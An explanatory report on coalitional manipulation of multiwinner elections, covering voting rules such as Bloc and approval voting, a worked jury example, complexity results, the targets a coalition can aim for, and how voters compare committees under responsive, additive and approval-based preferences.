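# Coalitional manipulation of multiwinner elections: what a coalition can aim for when the outcome is a set of winners

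## What does it mean to manipulate an election with several winners?

A multiwinner election fills several places from one set of ballots. Such elections choose city councils, school boards, parliaments and shortlists of job applicants. Lieberman and Jones (2026), in *Strategic Voting Axioms for Multiwinner Elections*, mention Scotland, Australia and the United States among the countries that use them for local or federal government. Voters can sometimes get a result they like better by misstating their preferences on the ballot. Voting theorists call this manipulation, or strategic voting, and call it coalitional manipulation when a group of voters coordinates its ballots.

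"Manipulation" is a technical term here and does not imply fraud. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, the most often cited case is the American presidential election of 2000, in which many people who ranked Ralph Nader first voted for their second choice, typically Al Gore. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, acknowledge that such behaviour may not seem manipulative in the ordinary sense, but they still see harms in it. A candidate whom most voters like can lose because everyone expects that candidate to lose, and well-informed voters can cast more effective ballots than the rest.

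Most of the theory of manipulation concerns elections with one winner. Meir, Procaccia and colleagues (2008), in *Complexity of Strategic Behavior in Multi-Winner Elections*, extended the computational part to several winners, but with a single manipulator. Bredereck, Kaczmarczyk and Niedermeier (2019), in *On Coalitional Manipulation for Multiwinner Elections*, replaced the single manipulator with a coalition and knew of no earlier work that had done so.

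### From ballots to a committee

An election has m candidates and k seats. The k winners, whether people or things, form the committee. In this report, "committee" never refers to the voters, even when they are a jury or a hiring panel.

Under the rules that matter most here, voters give points to candidates and the k candidates with the most points win. Under ℓ-Bloc, each voter gives one point to each of exactly ℓ candidates. The single non-transferable vote (SNTV) is the case ℓ = 1, and Bloc voting is the case ℓ = k. Under approval voting, each voter gives one point to each candidate she approves, and she may approve any number.

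Suppose five voters elect two of the four candidates a, b, c and d. Voters 1 and 2 rank them a, b, c, d. Voters 3 and 4 rank them c, b, a, d, and voter 5 ranks them d, a, b, c. Under approval voting, voters 1 and 2 approve their top three candidates and the other voters approve their top two.

| Rule | a | b | c | d | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNTV | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | a, c |
| Bloc | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | a, b |
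| Approval voting | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | b, c |

Every row has the same preferences but a different committee. No voter ranks b first, so b gets no points under SNTV, yet b comes top under Bloc. If two candidates had tied for the last seat, the rule would also have needed a way to break the tie.

A sincere ballot reports the voter's true preferences. Under ℓ-Bloc, it gives a point to each of her ℓ favourites. Under approval voting, a voter who has only a ranking has several sincere ballots, as Meir and colleagues point out, because any ballot on which she prefers every approved candidate to every unapproved one is sincere. In the example, voters 1 and 2 could leave c off their ballots and still vote sincerely. The score of c would fall to 2, and the committee would change from b and c to a and b, which both voters prefer. One way to avoid this ambiguity is to assume that each voter has a definite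 set of candidates she really approves. Her sincere ballot is then exactly that set, and leaving off any of its members counts as manipulation.

### One insincere ballot, and several

A voter manipulates an election when she submits an insincere ballot and gets a better result than her sincere ballot would have given, with all other ballots unchanged. Lieberman and Jones give an example with five voters, five candidates and two seats. Voters rank as many candidates as they like; the top candidate on a ballot gets four points, the next three, and so on, and an unranked candidate gets none. Voter 1's sincere ranking is a, b, c. If she submits it, b gets 13 points, c 12 and a 11, so b and c win. If she ranks only a and b, c loses her two points and drops to 10, so a and b win. She has clearly gained, since her favourite has replaced her third choice and the other winner is the same. Many changes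 of committee are harder to judge, and comparing them requires some measure of how much each voter values each candidate.

A coalition consists of r voters who agree on their ballots in order to change the result. The other n voters have already cast theirs. The coalition's ballots need not be alike, and the rule is applied to all n + r ballots. In the single-winner version that Conitzer and Walsh describe, the only question is whether some choice of the r ballots makes a given candidate win. They acknowledge that the name "manipulation" is debatable when the coalition can do this with sincere ballots, but the name remains in use.

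Nearly all of this work assumes that the manipulators know every other ballot. Conitzer and Walsh call this assumption strong and, except in extreme circumstances, a rough approximation at best. The usual defence is that if the right ballots are hard to find with full knowledge, they are still hard to find when the manipulators have only probabilities. That seems right, but it supports only the results that show manipulation is hard. A coalition that could easily compute its ballots from a complete list of the others may be unable to do so without it.

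In some models, the manipulator does not know how others will vote. In *Trading Proportionality for Strategic Robustness in Multi-Winner Approval Voting* (2026), she looks for a ballot that is "safe", meaning it never leaves her worse off, and "profitable", meaning it leaves her better off for at least one combination of the unknown ballots. In one example with six voters, three candidates and two seats, a voter who approves of c1 and c2 reports only c2. This puts neither candidate's election at risk, and for some combinations of the other ballots both win, whereas only c1 would have won with an honest ballot.

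### The jury

Bredereck and colleagues introduce their subject with an example. A university wants two pieces of classical music for its graduation ceremony, and a jury of seven chooses them from six candidates by Bloc voting, so each juror approves two. The candidates are two works by Beethoven (b1, a piano concerto, and b2, a symphony), two concertos by Mozart (m1 and m2), and two modern pieces (o1, from the video game *Final Fantasy*, and o2, from the film *Pirates of the Caribbean*).

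Three of the jurors are juniors, who approve o1 and o2. Of the four seniors, two are Mozart enthusiasts who approve m1 and m2, and two are Beethoven enthusiasts who approve b1 and b2. When everyone votes sincerely, o1 and o2 get three approvals each and every other piece gets two, so the modern pieces win. Four of the seven jurors approved neither. The seniors cast eight approvals to the juniors' six, but spread them over four pieces.

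The four seniors agree to approve b1 and m1. Those two pieces now have four approvals each, while o1 and o2 still have three, so the ceremony gets one work by Beethoven and one by Mozart. Each senior has given up a piece she likes for one by the other composer. In the notation above, m = 6, k = 2, n = 3 and r = 4.

No senior could have done this alone. Suppose one Beethoven enthusiast manipulates and the other six voters are sincere. Without her ballot, o1 and o2 have three approvals, m1 and m2 have two, and b1 and b2 have one. She can add at most one approval to any piece, so b1 reaches only two and stays behind o1 and o2. Her best option against the modern pieces is to approve m1 and m2, which creates a four-way tie at three. The same holds for a Mozart enthusiast, with the composers exchanged. Even three seniors cannot secure the agreed result. If a Mozart enthusiast votes sincerely instead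 of joining, b1 gets at most three approvals, which only ties it with o1 and o2. If a Beethoven enthusiast does so, the same is true of m1.

The voting rule also matters. Suppose the university had used SNTV and all three juniors had given their single point to o1. Beating o1 would then take four points, which is all the seniors have. They could elect b1, but o1 would take the other seat.

The seniors could have elected a different pair, and nothing so far explains why they should have chosen b1 and m1. Whether all four of them are better off depends on how much a Beethoven enthusiast likes Mozart's Clarinet Concerto.

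### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

When an election has one winner and at least three candidates, every acceptable voting rule sometimes rewards insincere voting. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard published in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975, covers rules that always elect exactly one candidate and let voters have any preferences. Under any such rule, either one fixed voter's favourite always wins, or some candidate can never win, or some voter can sometimes do better by misreporting her preferences.

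Rules that have a dictator or a candidate who cannot win are unacceptable in most settings, and the remaining rules can be manipulated. Conitzer and Walsh review ways to avoid the theorem's conditions. If the candidates lie along a line, such as from left to right, and each voter likes candidates less the further they are from her favourite on either side, then electing the median voter's favourite gives nobody a reason to lie. But an election organiser cannot make voters' preferences fit this pattern. For several winners, Meir and colleagues point to a generalisation of the theorem by John Duggan and Thomas Schwartz, and Lieberman and Jones found that none of the multiwinner rules they examined was completely immune to strategic voting.

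In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick suggested another kind of protection. Even if a rule can be manipulated in principle, the insincere ballots that would work may be too hard to compute. Much of the research on coalitions studies how hard that computation is, using terms from computer science.

### What "hard" means

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as the square or the cube. For example, counting the points in an ℓ-Bloc election takes polynomial time, since doubling the number of voters about doubles the work. Theorists usually treat polynomial-time algorithms as fast. When the work grows exponentially, a single extra candidate or voter can double it.

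NP is the class of problems, such as Sudoku, whose proposed answers can be checked quickly, though for many of them no quick way of finding an answer is known. A problem is NP-hard if a fast (polynomial-time) algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Whether any NP-hard problem has such an algorithm is the P versus NP question. It was still open in late November 2026, when Basu and Sabin (2026) reported in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

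Researchers prove that a problem is NP-hard by a reduction, which shows how to rewrite every instance of a known NP-hard problem as an instance of the new one. Conitzer and Walsh give one for a coalition in an election with a single winner. Under the veto rule, the candidate whom the fewest voters rank last wins. Suppose the votes have different weights, as shareholders' votes do, and the coalition wants a to beat b and c. An outside vote already counts against a, so the coalition must cast more weight than that against b, and also against c. Conitzer and Walsh choose the numbers so that the coalition can do both only by splitting its weight into two equal halves. Deciding whether a list of whole numbers splits into two halves with the same sum is an NP-complete problem (one that is NP-hard and itself in NP), so a fast general method for this coalition would solve that problem too.

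The same example shows the limits of such a proof, because a coalition can find its ballots quickly when the weights are small numbers. NP-hardness means that, if P and NP differ, every algorithm is slow on some inputs, but those inputs may not arise in real elections. The single transferable vote, a rule that eliminates candidates round by round, is NP-hard to manipulate, yet Walsh could often compute a manipulation quickly in experiments with hundreds of candidates.

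We can measure difficulty more finely by identifying which part of the input makes a problem hard. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable with respect to a quantity ρ if an algorithm solves it in at most f(ρ) · |I|^c steps, where |I| is the size of the input, c is a constant and f is any computable function, even one that grows very quickly. Any faster-than-polynomial growth then depends on ρ alone, so the algorithm is fast whenever ρ is small. For a manipulating coalition, natural choices of ρ are the number of seats k and the number of coalition members r.

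Bredereck and colleagues use this measure throughout. Two network problems compared in Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* illustrate the distinction it draws. Vertex Cover asks for s points of a network such that every link has at least one end among them. An algorithm can take any uncovered link and try adding each of its two ends, which gives at most 2^s branches after s choices. Clique asks for s points that are all linked to one another, and the straightforward method checks every group of s points. In a network of 1,000 points with s = 10, that is about a thousand branches for Vertex Cover and more than 10^23 groups for Clique.

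Clique, with respect to s, is the standard example of a W[1]-hard problem. If any W[1]-hard problem were fixed-parameter tractable, every problem in the class W[1] would be, and most researchers believe they are not all tractable in this sense. The class W[2] contains W[1], and its standard example is Set Cover, which asks whether at most h sets from a given collection together contain every element. A proof that a problem is W[1]-hard or W[2]-hard is therefore strong evidence that no algorithm is fast whenever the named quantity is small. A manipulation problem can be W[2]-hard with respect to the number of seats and still be fixed-parameter tractable with respect to another quantity.

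Another argument for this belief relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how much time any algorithm needs to solve 3-SAT, a logic problem. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) reports that two 2026 preprints, one by OpenAI and one by Anthropic's model Claude, claim to refute the hypothesis. A refutation would not by itself make W[1]-hard problems fixed-parameter tractable. Molter also shows that some lower bounds historically based on the hypothesis follow from the weaker assumption that W[1] contains problems that are not fixed-parameter tractable.

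## Why is naming a target not enough?

The four seniors on the jury chose b1 and m1 from several pairs they could have elected. In an election with one winner, a coalition can postpone such a choice until it has tried out every possible result.

### Trying every candidate

Suppose the ceremony had room for one piece and each juror had one vote. The three juniors vote for o1. If the four seniors all voted for b1, it would win by four votes to three. By testing each of the six pieces this way, they find that they could elect any of them. They can then elect the one they like best.

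Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang state this generally in *When Are Elections with Few Candidates Hard to Manipulate?* A coalition may count as a success any winner whom every member prefers to the sincere winner. If its members can pay one another, it may instead accept any winner who gives them a higher total utility, where a utility is a number that measures how much a voter values a result. Under either standard, the coalition can check each acceptable candidate to see whether some choice of ballots makes that candidate win. With m candidates, this takes at most m times as long as checking one. A theorist who assumes a fixed target therefore gives up very little, since a fast method for one target also gives a fast method for finding the best.

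Results showing that manipulation is hard also carry over. If every coalition member gives utility 1 to the same candidate and 0 to all the others, the coalition's only sensible aim is to elect that candidate. If that is hard in general, so is any broader problem that includes it.

Trying every candidate as a target works only if the rule is deterministic and the coalition knows all the other ballots. Otherwise each choice of ballots produces a lottery over winners, and the coalition can no longer work out which ballots are best from a list of the candidates who could win.

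Even if the coalition tried every candidate, its Beethoven and Mozart enthusiasts would still disagree about which piece to elect. But they would be choosing among six results, and each member's ranking of the pieces is already a ranking of those results.

### Counting the committees

When m candidates compete for k seats, the possible outcomes are the committees of k candidates. There are "m choose k" of them, or 15 for two seats and six candidates. A committee is reachable if the coalition can cast ballots that make that committee win while the other ballots stay fixed.

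The seniors can make any of the 15 pairs win. The juniors' ballots give o1 and o2 three points each. Six pairs contain neither modern piece. If all four seniors approve both pieces in such a pair, each piece gets four points and the pair wins. Eight pairs combine one modern piece with one by Beethoven or Mozart, such as o1 and b1. If all four seniors approve those two, o1 gets seven points, b1 gets four and o2 gets three, so o1 and b1 win. The last pair, o1 and o2, wins when the seniors vote sincerely.

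They have this much power because they outnumber the juniors. When all r members of a coalition approve the same k candidates under Bloc voting, each of those candidates has at least r points, and no other candidate has more than n. The coalition can therefore elect any committee when r is greater than n. Smaller coalitions can do less. If only the two Beethoven enthusiasts coordinate, while the Mozart enthusiasts vote sincerely, they can elect any of the six pairs from o1, o2, m1 and m2, none of which includes anything by Beethoven.

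Fifteen pairs are few enough to test one by one, but the number of possible committees soon becomes too large for that. With 30 candidates and 10 seats there are 30,045,015 committees, and a computer testing a million per second would finish in half a minute. With 60 candidates and 20 seats there are about 4.2 × 10^15, and the same computer would need more than 130 years. A single-winner election with 60 candidates needs only 60 tests.

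Even a coalition with unlimited time would have to decide which of the reachable committees it likes best, and a member's ranking of the six pieces does not by itself rank the 15 pairs. Several committees may also tie for best. Bredereck and colleagues object to fixed targets partly because a coalition can consider exponentially many committees equally good. For example, if the members like 20 of the 30 candidates equally well, 184,756 different committees of ten contain only favourites, and the coalition has no reason to name one over another. In the jury, the six pairs without a modern piece are equally good in one sense, since the two pieces in each pair receive a total of four sincere approvals from the seniors.

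### The targets that researchers have used

Much of the literature on multiwinner elections gives the manipulators a fixed target. The simplest is a single candidate whom they want on the committee. In *Computational Aspects of Multi-Winner Approval Voting*, Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues (2015) call the problem of whether a coalition's ballots can get that candidate elected "winner manipulation". This model suits supporters who care about only one candidate. Closely related problems are also useful when nobody is manipulating. *Bribery as a Measure of Candidate Success* (2021) measures how well a losing candidate did by the number of ballot changes needed to give that candidate a seat.

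For the seniors, a single-candidate target ignores one of the two winners. Suppose they aim only to elect b1. Each of them approves b1 and another piece she likes. The Beethoven enthusiasts choose b2, one Mozart enthusiast chooses m1, and the other chooses m2. Then b1 wins with four points, but o1 and o2 have three each, more than any other remaining piece, so one of them takes the second place. Measured by the target, this outcome is as good as electing b1 and m1. Bredereck and colleagues call the single-candidate target unrealistic for this reason, especially in shortlisting, where voters usually want a group of similarly good candidates.

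Under some rules, even a voter who cares about only one candidate has to consider who wins the other seats. Reweighted approval voting fills the seats one at a time, and a voter's ballot counts for half once one candidate she approves has won, for a third once two have, and so on. In an example by Aziz and colleagues, nine voters elect two of four candidates, ties go to the alphabetically earlier candidate, and voter 1 wants a to win. If she approves only a, the seats go to b and c. If she approves d as well, d takes the first seat, the ballots of everyone who approved d drop to half their weight, and a takes the second seat.

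The opposite target is to keep a given candidate out. This suits voters who are united only by their dislike of that candidate. Conitzer and colleagues also connect it with vote counting, since organisers can stop collecting ballots once the outstanding ones cannot unseat the presumed winner. According to Yang (2020), in *On the Complexity of Destructive Bribery in Approval-Based Multi-winner Voting*, keeping a candidate out seems to have had less attention than getting one elected in the multiwinner case.

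With one winner, keeping a candidate out means electing somebody else, so a coalition needs at most m − 1 tests, one for each other candidate. With k seats, k other candidates have to finish ahead of the unwanted one, and the coalition has to choose them and divide its support among them. Aziz and colleagues found that this makes exclusion harder than election under satisfaction approval voting, where each voter splits one point equally among the candidates she approves. Coalition members who want to elect a given candidate do best to approve only that candidate, so it is easy to check whether they can succeed, but deciding whether they can keep a given candidate out is NP-complete.

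A coalition can also try to keep out a whole set of candidates. *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2023) studies this aim for an outsider who adds or deletes candidates. With one seat and one unwanted candidate, the aim reduces to the single-winner problem. In the jury example, it comes close to what the seniors agreed on, that the ceremony should have music by traditional composers. Six pairs meet that condition. One is b1 and b2, which contains nothing the Mozart enthusiasts approve, and the target gives no reason to prefer b1 and m1 to it.

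Meir and colleagues mention a more demanding aim, to elect every member of a favourite set. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020) calls the corresponding problem "subset manipulation". This aim would suit a small party that has nominated four people for ten seats and does not mind who gets the other six. But under this aim, electing three of the four would count the same as electing none.

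The most demanding target names the whole committee. Aziz and colleagues call this "winning set manipulation". Even with this target, a coalition may still have to think about which ballots to cast. Aziz and colleagues give an example under satisfaction approval voting in which two voters want to elect exactly a, b and c from seven candidates. One earlier ballot approves a and b, and three others approve d, e, f and g, so a and b have half a point each, c has none and each of the other four has three quarters. If both voters approve a, b and c, then c gets only two thirds of a point and loses. No other ballot works either if both cast it. They succeed if one approves c alone and the other approves a and b, which gives all three candidates one point.

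### One form for all four

Meir and colleagues use a more general aim. The manipulator gives each candidate a utility, and she succeeds if the utilities of the k winners add up to at least some threshold t. Utilities of 0 and 1 are enough to express every target described so far. For example, to keep a candidate out, she gives that candidate 0 and everybody else 1, and sets t = k. The winners' utilities then add up to k only if the unwanted candidate is not among them. Members of a coalition who share a target can all use the same utilities.

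The table applies this to an election with 30 candidates and 10 seats. Its last column gives the number of committees that meet each target, whether or not a particular coalition could get them elected.

| Target | Candidates with utility 1 | Threshold t | Committees that meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elect a given candidate | that candidate | 1 | 10,015,005 |
| Exclude a given candidate | all the others | 10 | 20,030,010 |
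| Elect all of a given four | those four | 4 | 230,230 |
| Elect exactly a given ten | those ten | 10 | 1 |

When ten winners are chosen from 30 candidates, there are about 30 million possible committees. A coalition that aims only to elect one particular candidate treats the roughly ten million committees that include that candidate as equally good and the other twenty million as equally bad. If it instead names all ten winners, it treats every other committee as a failure. Most groups of voters would draw finer distinctions between committees than either target does.

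Obraztsova, Zick and Elkind (2013), in *On Manipulation in Multi-Winner Elections Based on Scoring Rules*, object that an exact target makes the manipulator "extremely inflexible", because she would be as unhappy with nine of her ten candidates as with none. They also argue that the target has no clear meaning when ties are broken at random, since her ballot then produces a lottery over committees and may yield the preferred one only some of the time. They instead use utilities and a threshold, which the manipulator compares with her expected utility under random tie-breaking.

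Yang (2023), in *Complexity of Manipulating and Controlling Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting*, makes a different objection. Exponentially many committees may be better for the manipulators than the one they would get by voting sincerely, so Yang considers it not very realistic to assume that they have one clear target set. The jury is a small example of this. No senior approved o1 or o2, and each of the other 14 pairs contains at least one piece by Beethoven or Mozart. If the seniors simply count the winners they approve, each of those 14 pairs makes at least two seniors better off and none worse off. A coalition with the fixed target b1 and m1 would reject the other 13, including b1 and m2, which suits the seniors just as well. Yang's manipulators instead accept any committee that contains more of the candidates they approve than the sincere result does, or, in a stricter version, one that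 keeps all their approved winners and adds another.

Both objections hold for most coalitions, but a fixed target does suit some. A party that nominates exactly as many candidates as there are seats has already named its committee, so its voters need not compare any others. Utilities can also represent this case. Obraztsova and colleagues point out that assigning utility 1 to every candidate on the slate and 0 to everyone else, with a threshold of k, gives exactly the same aim.

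Even for a party with a slate, the version with utilities is better, because the party can adjust the threshold. Few parties would regard winning nine of ten seats as a defeat. Suppose there are 30 candidates and 10 seats, and the party assigns utility 1 to each of the ten candidates on its slate and 0 to everyone else. Then 8,751 committees meet a threshold of 8, and the party could look for the highest threshold it can meet. To express that its leader's seat matters more than the others, the party needs utilities other than 0 and 1.

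Another option is to drop the target. In *The Geometry of Coalition Power*, Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026) contrast targeted manipulation with the extent of a coalition's influence, which they measure by the number of current winners it can replace, regardless of who takes their seats.

### Many committees, but not always a hard search

These numbers rule out testing the committees one by one, but a coalition may still be able to find its best committee by a faster method.

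Suppose that a coalition can elect any committee, as the seniors can, and that it values a committee at the sum of the coalition members' utilities for the ten winners. It can add up the members' utilities for each of the 30 candidates and elect the ten with the highest totals, without listing the 30 million committees. Bredereck and colleagues show that a coalition with too few votes to elect those ten can still find the best committee it can reach under ℓ-Bloc in polynomial time. They also show that the problem becomes NP-hard if the coalition instead wants to do as well as possible for its least satisfied member. The coalition can reach the same committees in both cases, so the difference in difficulty comes from what it is aiming for.

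## How does one voter compare two committees?

A coalition can look for its best reachable committee only if each member knows which committees she prefers. With two or more seats, her ranking of the candidates may not determine this. Obraztsova and colleagues point out that a voter who ranks four candidates in the order a, b, c, d could prefer either {a, d} or {b, c}. If she values them at 10, 6, 5 and 0, then {b, c} is better by a total of 11 to 10, but if she values them at 10, 4, 3 and 0, then {a, d} is better by 10 to 7.

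### How far a ranking goes

If a voter ranks four candidates a, b, c, d from best to worst, there are six possible committees of two and 15 comparisons between them. Fourteen of these follow from one principle: a committee improves when a candidate the voter likes better replaces one of the winners. Economists call preferences that follow this principle responsive. A responsive voter prefers {a, b} to {a, c} because b replaces c. She also prefers {a, c} to {b, d}, because replacing b with a and d with c are both improvements. The principle does not settle the comparison between {a, d} and {b, c}, because {a, d} contains both her favourite and the candidate she likes least.

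*Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) describes how the responsiveness principle is used in the theory of college admissions, where a college ranks individual applicants but must compare whole classes of a fixed size. *Computing and Testing Pareto Optimal Committees* (Aziz, Lang and Monnot, 2018) defines the responsive ordering of committees by matching. Committee W is at least as good as committee V if the voter can match each member of V with a different member of W whom she likes at least as much.

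Counting the winners at or above each position in the ranking gives the same answer. The counts for {a, d} are 1, 1, 1, 2, and those for {b, c} are 0, 1, 2, 2. One committee is better than another if its counts are never lower and at least one is higher. {a, d} has the higher count at the first position and {b, c} at the third, so the ranking alone doesn't determine which is better.

The share of open comparisons grows with the size of the election. It is one in 15 in this example, 35 in 190 with six candidates and three seats, and about 73 per cent with 30 candidates and 10 seats.

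A voter could still try to order all committees from her ranking alone, and Aziz, Lang and Monnot discuss several ways to do this. If she compares the best winners first, and the next best only when those are the same, she prefers {a, d} to {b, c}. Comparing the worst winners first reverses that preference. This second method suits a parent who chooses films for a child, or a cautious voter who expects one committee member to decide a crucial question but does not know which one.

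These methods are extreme, but a theorem by Walter Bossert, which Barberà and colleagues report, shows that moderate alternatives are impossible under the following conditions. Suppose a voter strictly ranks at least 2k + 1 candidates and wants a complete, responsive ordering of the committees that depends only on the candidates' relative positions in her ranking. Then she has to compare committees one rank at a time, in some fixed order of ranks, and the first difference decides. If she compares the best winners first, for example, a committee with a worse best winner loses even if its second and third winners are much better. A voter who would accept a worse winner in one seat for a better one in another therefore needs more than her ranking to compare committees.

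### Adding up the values

Numbers supply what is missing. If u(c) is a voter's utility for candidate c, then in the model of Meir and colleagues her utility for a committee W is the sum over its members:

u(W) = Σ u(c), over all c in W.

Under additive utility, a voter gives each candidate a value and prefers the committee whose members' values have the higher sum. Obraztsova and colleagues also require the values to fit the voter's ranking, so no candidate has a lower value than one ranked below them, though two candidates may have the same value.

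Only the differences between candidates' values affect how a voter compares committees. Every committee has k members, so adding 5 to every candidate's value adds 5k to every committee's total and changes no comparison. In the opening example, {a, d} beats {b, c} exactly when a's lead over b is greater than c's lead over d. With the values 10, 6, 5 and 0, the leads are 4 and 5, so {b, c} wins. With 10, 4, 3 and 0, they are 6 and 3, so {a, d} wins.

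The responsive ordering ranks one committee above another exactly when all additive voters with the same ranking of candidates agree on that comparison. Where it can't compare two committees, some utility values that fit the ranking favour one committee and other values favour the other. Aziz, Lang and Monnot call the responsive ordering the ordinal counterpart of additivity.

The values a voter assigns to the candidates can determine whether she should join a coalition. When the seniors on the jury agree to elect b1 and m1 instead of o1 and o2, each Beethoven enthusiast gets one piece she approves where she had none. Suppose one of them values b1 at 10, the modern pieces o1 and o2 at 6 and 5, and m1 at 0. The sincere result is worth 11 to her and the agreed one only 10, so she is better off if the plan fails. If she instead values o1 and o2 at 0, she gains 10 from the plan.

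If a voter gives utility 1 to each candidate she approves and 0 to the rest, her utility for a committee is the number of its members she approves. These 0/1 utilities make some manipulation problems computationally easier to solve, and they require only a list of approved candidates.

### Comparing committees by approvals

Researchers who study approval voting often know only which candidates each voter approves, so they must decide what counts as an improvement for her. Peters (2021) sets out three ways to do this in *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections*.

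The first is a cardinality gain, which means more approved winners than before. This is the comparison that 0/1 utilities give.

A voter can also compare committees by their Hamming distance from her ballot, which is the number of candidates she approves who lost plus the number she does not approve who won. In *An impossibility result for strongly group-strategyproof multi-winner approval-based voting*, Caragiannis, LeGrand and colleagues (2024) write this distance as |A| + |W| − 2|A ∩ W|, where A is the set of candidates she approves and W is the committee. When the committee's size is fixed, each extra approved winner reduces the distance by two, so the Hamming comparison always agrees with the cardinality comparison, which counts only approved winners.

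Hamming distance and the number of approved winners can rank outcomes differently when the number of winners is not fixed, as in a set of referendums on separate questions. Barrot, Lang and Yokoo (2017), in *Manipulation of Hamming-based Approval Voting for Multiple Referenda and Committee Elections*, consider a voter who wants the first of two candidates elected and the second rejected. By Hamming distance, electing only the first is best, electing both is as good as electing neither, and electing only the second is worst. By the number of approved winners, electing both is as good as electing only the first.

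The third comparison, which Yang's manipulators use, is stricter. A voter has a superset gain if every winner she approves keeps a seat and at least one more candidate she approves wins. Peters motivates it with a voter who approves a, b and c but likes a so much that she prefers a committee with only a to one with both b and c. If the result changes from {a, x, y} to {b, c, x}, she has a cardinality gain, because her number of approved winners rises from one to two, but no superset gain, because she loses a.

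A superset gain raises the number of approved winners, so it is also a cardinality gain. It benefits every additive voter who gives positive values to the candidates she approves and 0 to the rest, whatever those positive values are. No other change of committee has this property. If an approved winner loses a seat, a voter who values that candidate highly enough is worse off.

The table applies the comparisons to a voter who ranks six candidates in the order a, b, c, x, y, z and approves the first three. There are three seats, and the sincere result is {a, x, y}. The last two columns use additive utilities, with values listed in the order of her ranking. The sincere result is worth 10 to her under both.

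| New committee | Cardinality | Superset | Responsive | Values 10, 6, 5, 0, 0, 0 | Values 10, 4, 3, 0, 0, −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, x} | gain | gain | gain | gain (16) | gain (14) |
| {b, c, x} | gain | no gain | open | gain (11) | loss (7) |
| {a, b, z} | gain | gain | open | gain (16) | loss (9) |
| {b, x, y} | no gain | no gain | loss | loss (6) | loss (4) |

A superset gain can still leave a voter worse off, as in the third row. She keeps a and gains b, but z, whom she dislikes far more than x or y, also wins a seat. Her approval ballot does not show this dislike. As *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* notes, a ballot looks the same whether the voter is indifferent to the candidates she does not approve or opposed to them.

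In the last row, the voter has one approved winner before and after, but b has replaced her favourite. She is worse off according to her ranking, but not according to either approval comparison.

### Comparing sets of tied committees

Some rules return several tied committees, and a voter then has to compare one set of committees with another. Lackner and Skowron's *Approval-Based Multi-Winner Rules and Strategic Voting* introduced a comparison based on stochastic dominance, a concept from the theory of choice under risk. In the version Yang gives, one computes, for each number i, the share of the tied committees that contain at least i winners the voter approves of. One set dominates another if its share is never smaller and is larger for at least one i.

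Suppose again that a voter approves a, b and c, with three seats to fill, and that her sincere ballot elects {a, b, x}. With an insincere ballot, a and b win outright while c and x tie for the last seat. The tied committees are {a, b, x}, which contains two winners she approves, as before, and {a, b, c}, which contains three. The new result dominates the old one, so she has gained.

Now suppose the insincere ballot guarantees a seat only to a and leaves b, c, x and y tied for the other two seats. Of the six tied committees, one contains three approved winners, four contain two, and one contains just one, a.

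| Approved winners | Share after sincere ballot | Share after insincere ballot |
|---|---|---|
| at least 1 | 1 | 1 |
| at least 2 | 1 | 5/6 |
| at least 3 | 0 | 1/6 |

Neither result dominates. With the tie, the voter could get three approved winners instead of two, but is equally likely to get only one. The average is two in both cases, so a voter with 0/1 utilities who expects a random draw would be indifferent. Barrot and colleagues also consider optimists, who judge a tied set by its best committee, and pessimists, who judge it by its worst. Here the optimist prefers the tie and the pessimist prefers the certain result.

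The average number of approved winners is the sum of the shares in each column. A dominating set therefore has a higher average, but a higher average does not guarantee dominance. If each result is a single committee, every share is 0 or 1, and one committee dominates another exactly when it contains more approved winners. Stochastic dominance thus extends the cardinality comparison to ties.

### What additive utility leaves out

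With additive utility, a candidate is worth the same to a voter whoever else wins. Many real preferences over teams are not like that.

Suppose a university department has two posts to fill, and a and b are collaborators who achieve little apart. A voter prefers {a, b} to {c, d}, but if she cannot have both collaborators she wants neither, so she prefers {c, d} to {a, c} and to {b, d}. These preferences cannot be represented by giving each candidate a value and adding the values of a committee's members. Preferring {c, d} to {a, c} requires d to be worth more than a, and preferring {c, d} to {b, d} requires c to be worth more than b. Then c and d together are worth more than a and b, which contradicts her first preference.

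Candidates can also duplicate each other. If a and b are specialists in the same field, a voter may prefer b to c alongside d, but c to b alongside a. Adding up a separate value for each candidate cannot represent these preferences, because b's value would have to be both higher and lower than c's. Her preferences are not even responsive, since whether b is an improvement on c depends on the other winner. Barberà and colleagues observe that responsiveness reflects "a basic lack of complementarity among objects".

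Other voters are satisfied by a single representative. The Chamberlin–Courant rule treats every voter this way, electing the committee that gives the largest number of voters at least one winner they approve. For a voter who approves a and b and needs only one of them elected, {a, b}, {a, x}, {a, y} and {b, x} are equally good, and {x, y} is worse. Additive values can't represent these preferences, because the first four committees would be equally good only if all four candidates had the same value, and then {x, y} would be just as good.

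Proportional approval voting (PAV) counts a voter's first approved winner as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3 and so on, and elects the committee with the highest total over all voters. This scale falls between counting every approved winner equally and counting only the first. In an example in *Trading Proportionality for Strategic Robustness in Multi-Winner Approval Voting*, ten voters fill five seats and six of them approve the same five candidates. Approval voting elects all five, while Chamberlin–Courant gives the six voters one seat. If each of the six counts approved winners equally, the first committee is worth 5 to her and the second is worth 1. On the PAV scale, they are worth about 2.28 and 1. If she wants only one representative, the two committees are equally good.

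Under PAV utilities, each further approved winner adds less than the one before but always adds something, so these utilities never reverse a cardinality comparison between two single committees. The diminishing returns matter when a voter faces a tie. In the last example of the previous section, gaining a third approved winner would add 1/3 and losing the second, which is equally likely, would subtract 1/2, so a voter with PAV utilities would prefer the certain result. For a voter who wants only one representative, going from one approved winner to two is no gain, although it can be a gain under both the cardinality and superset comparisons.

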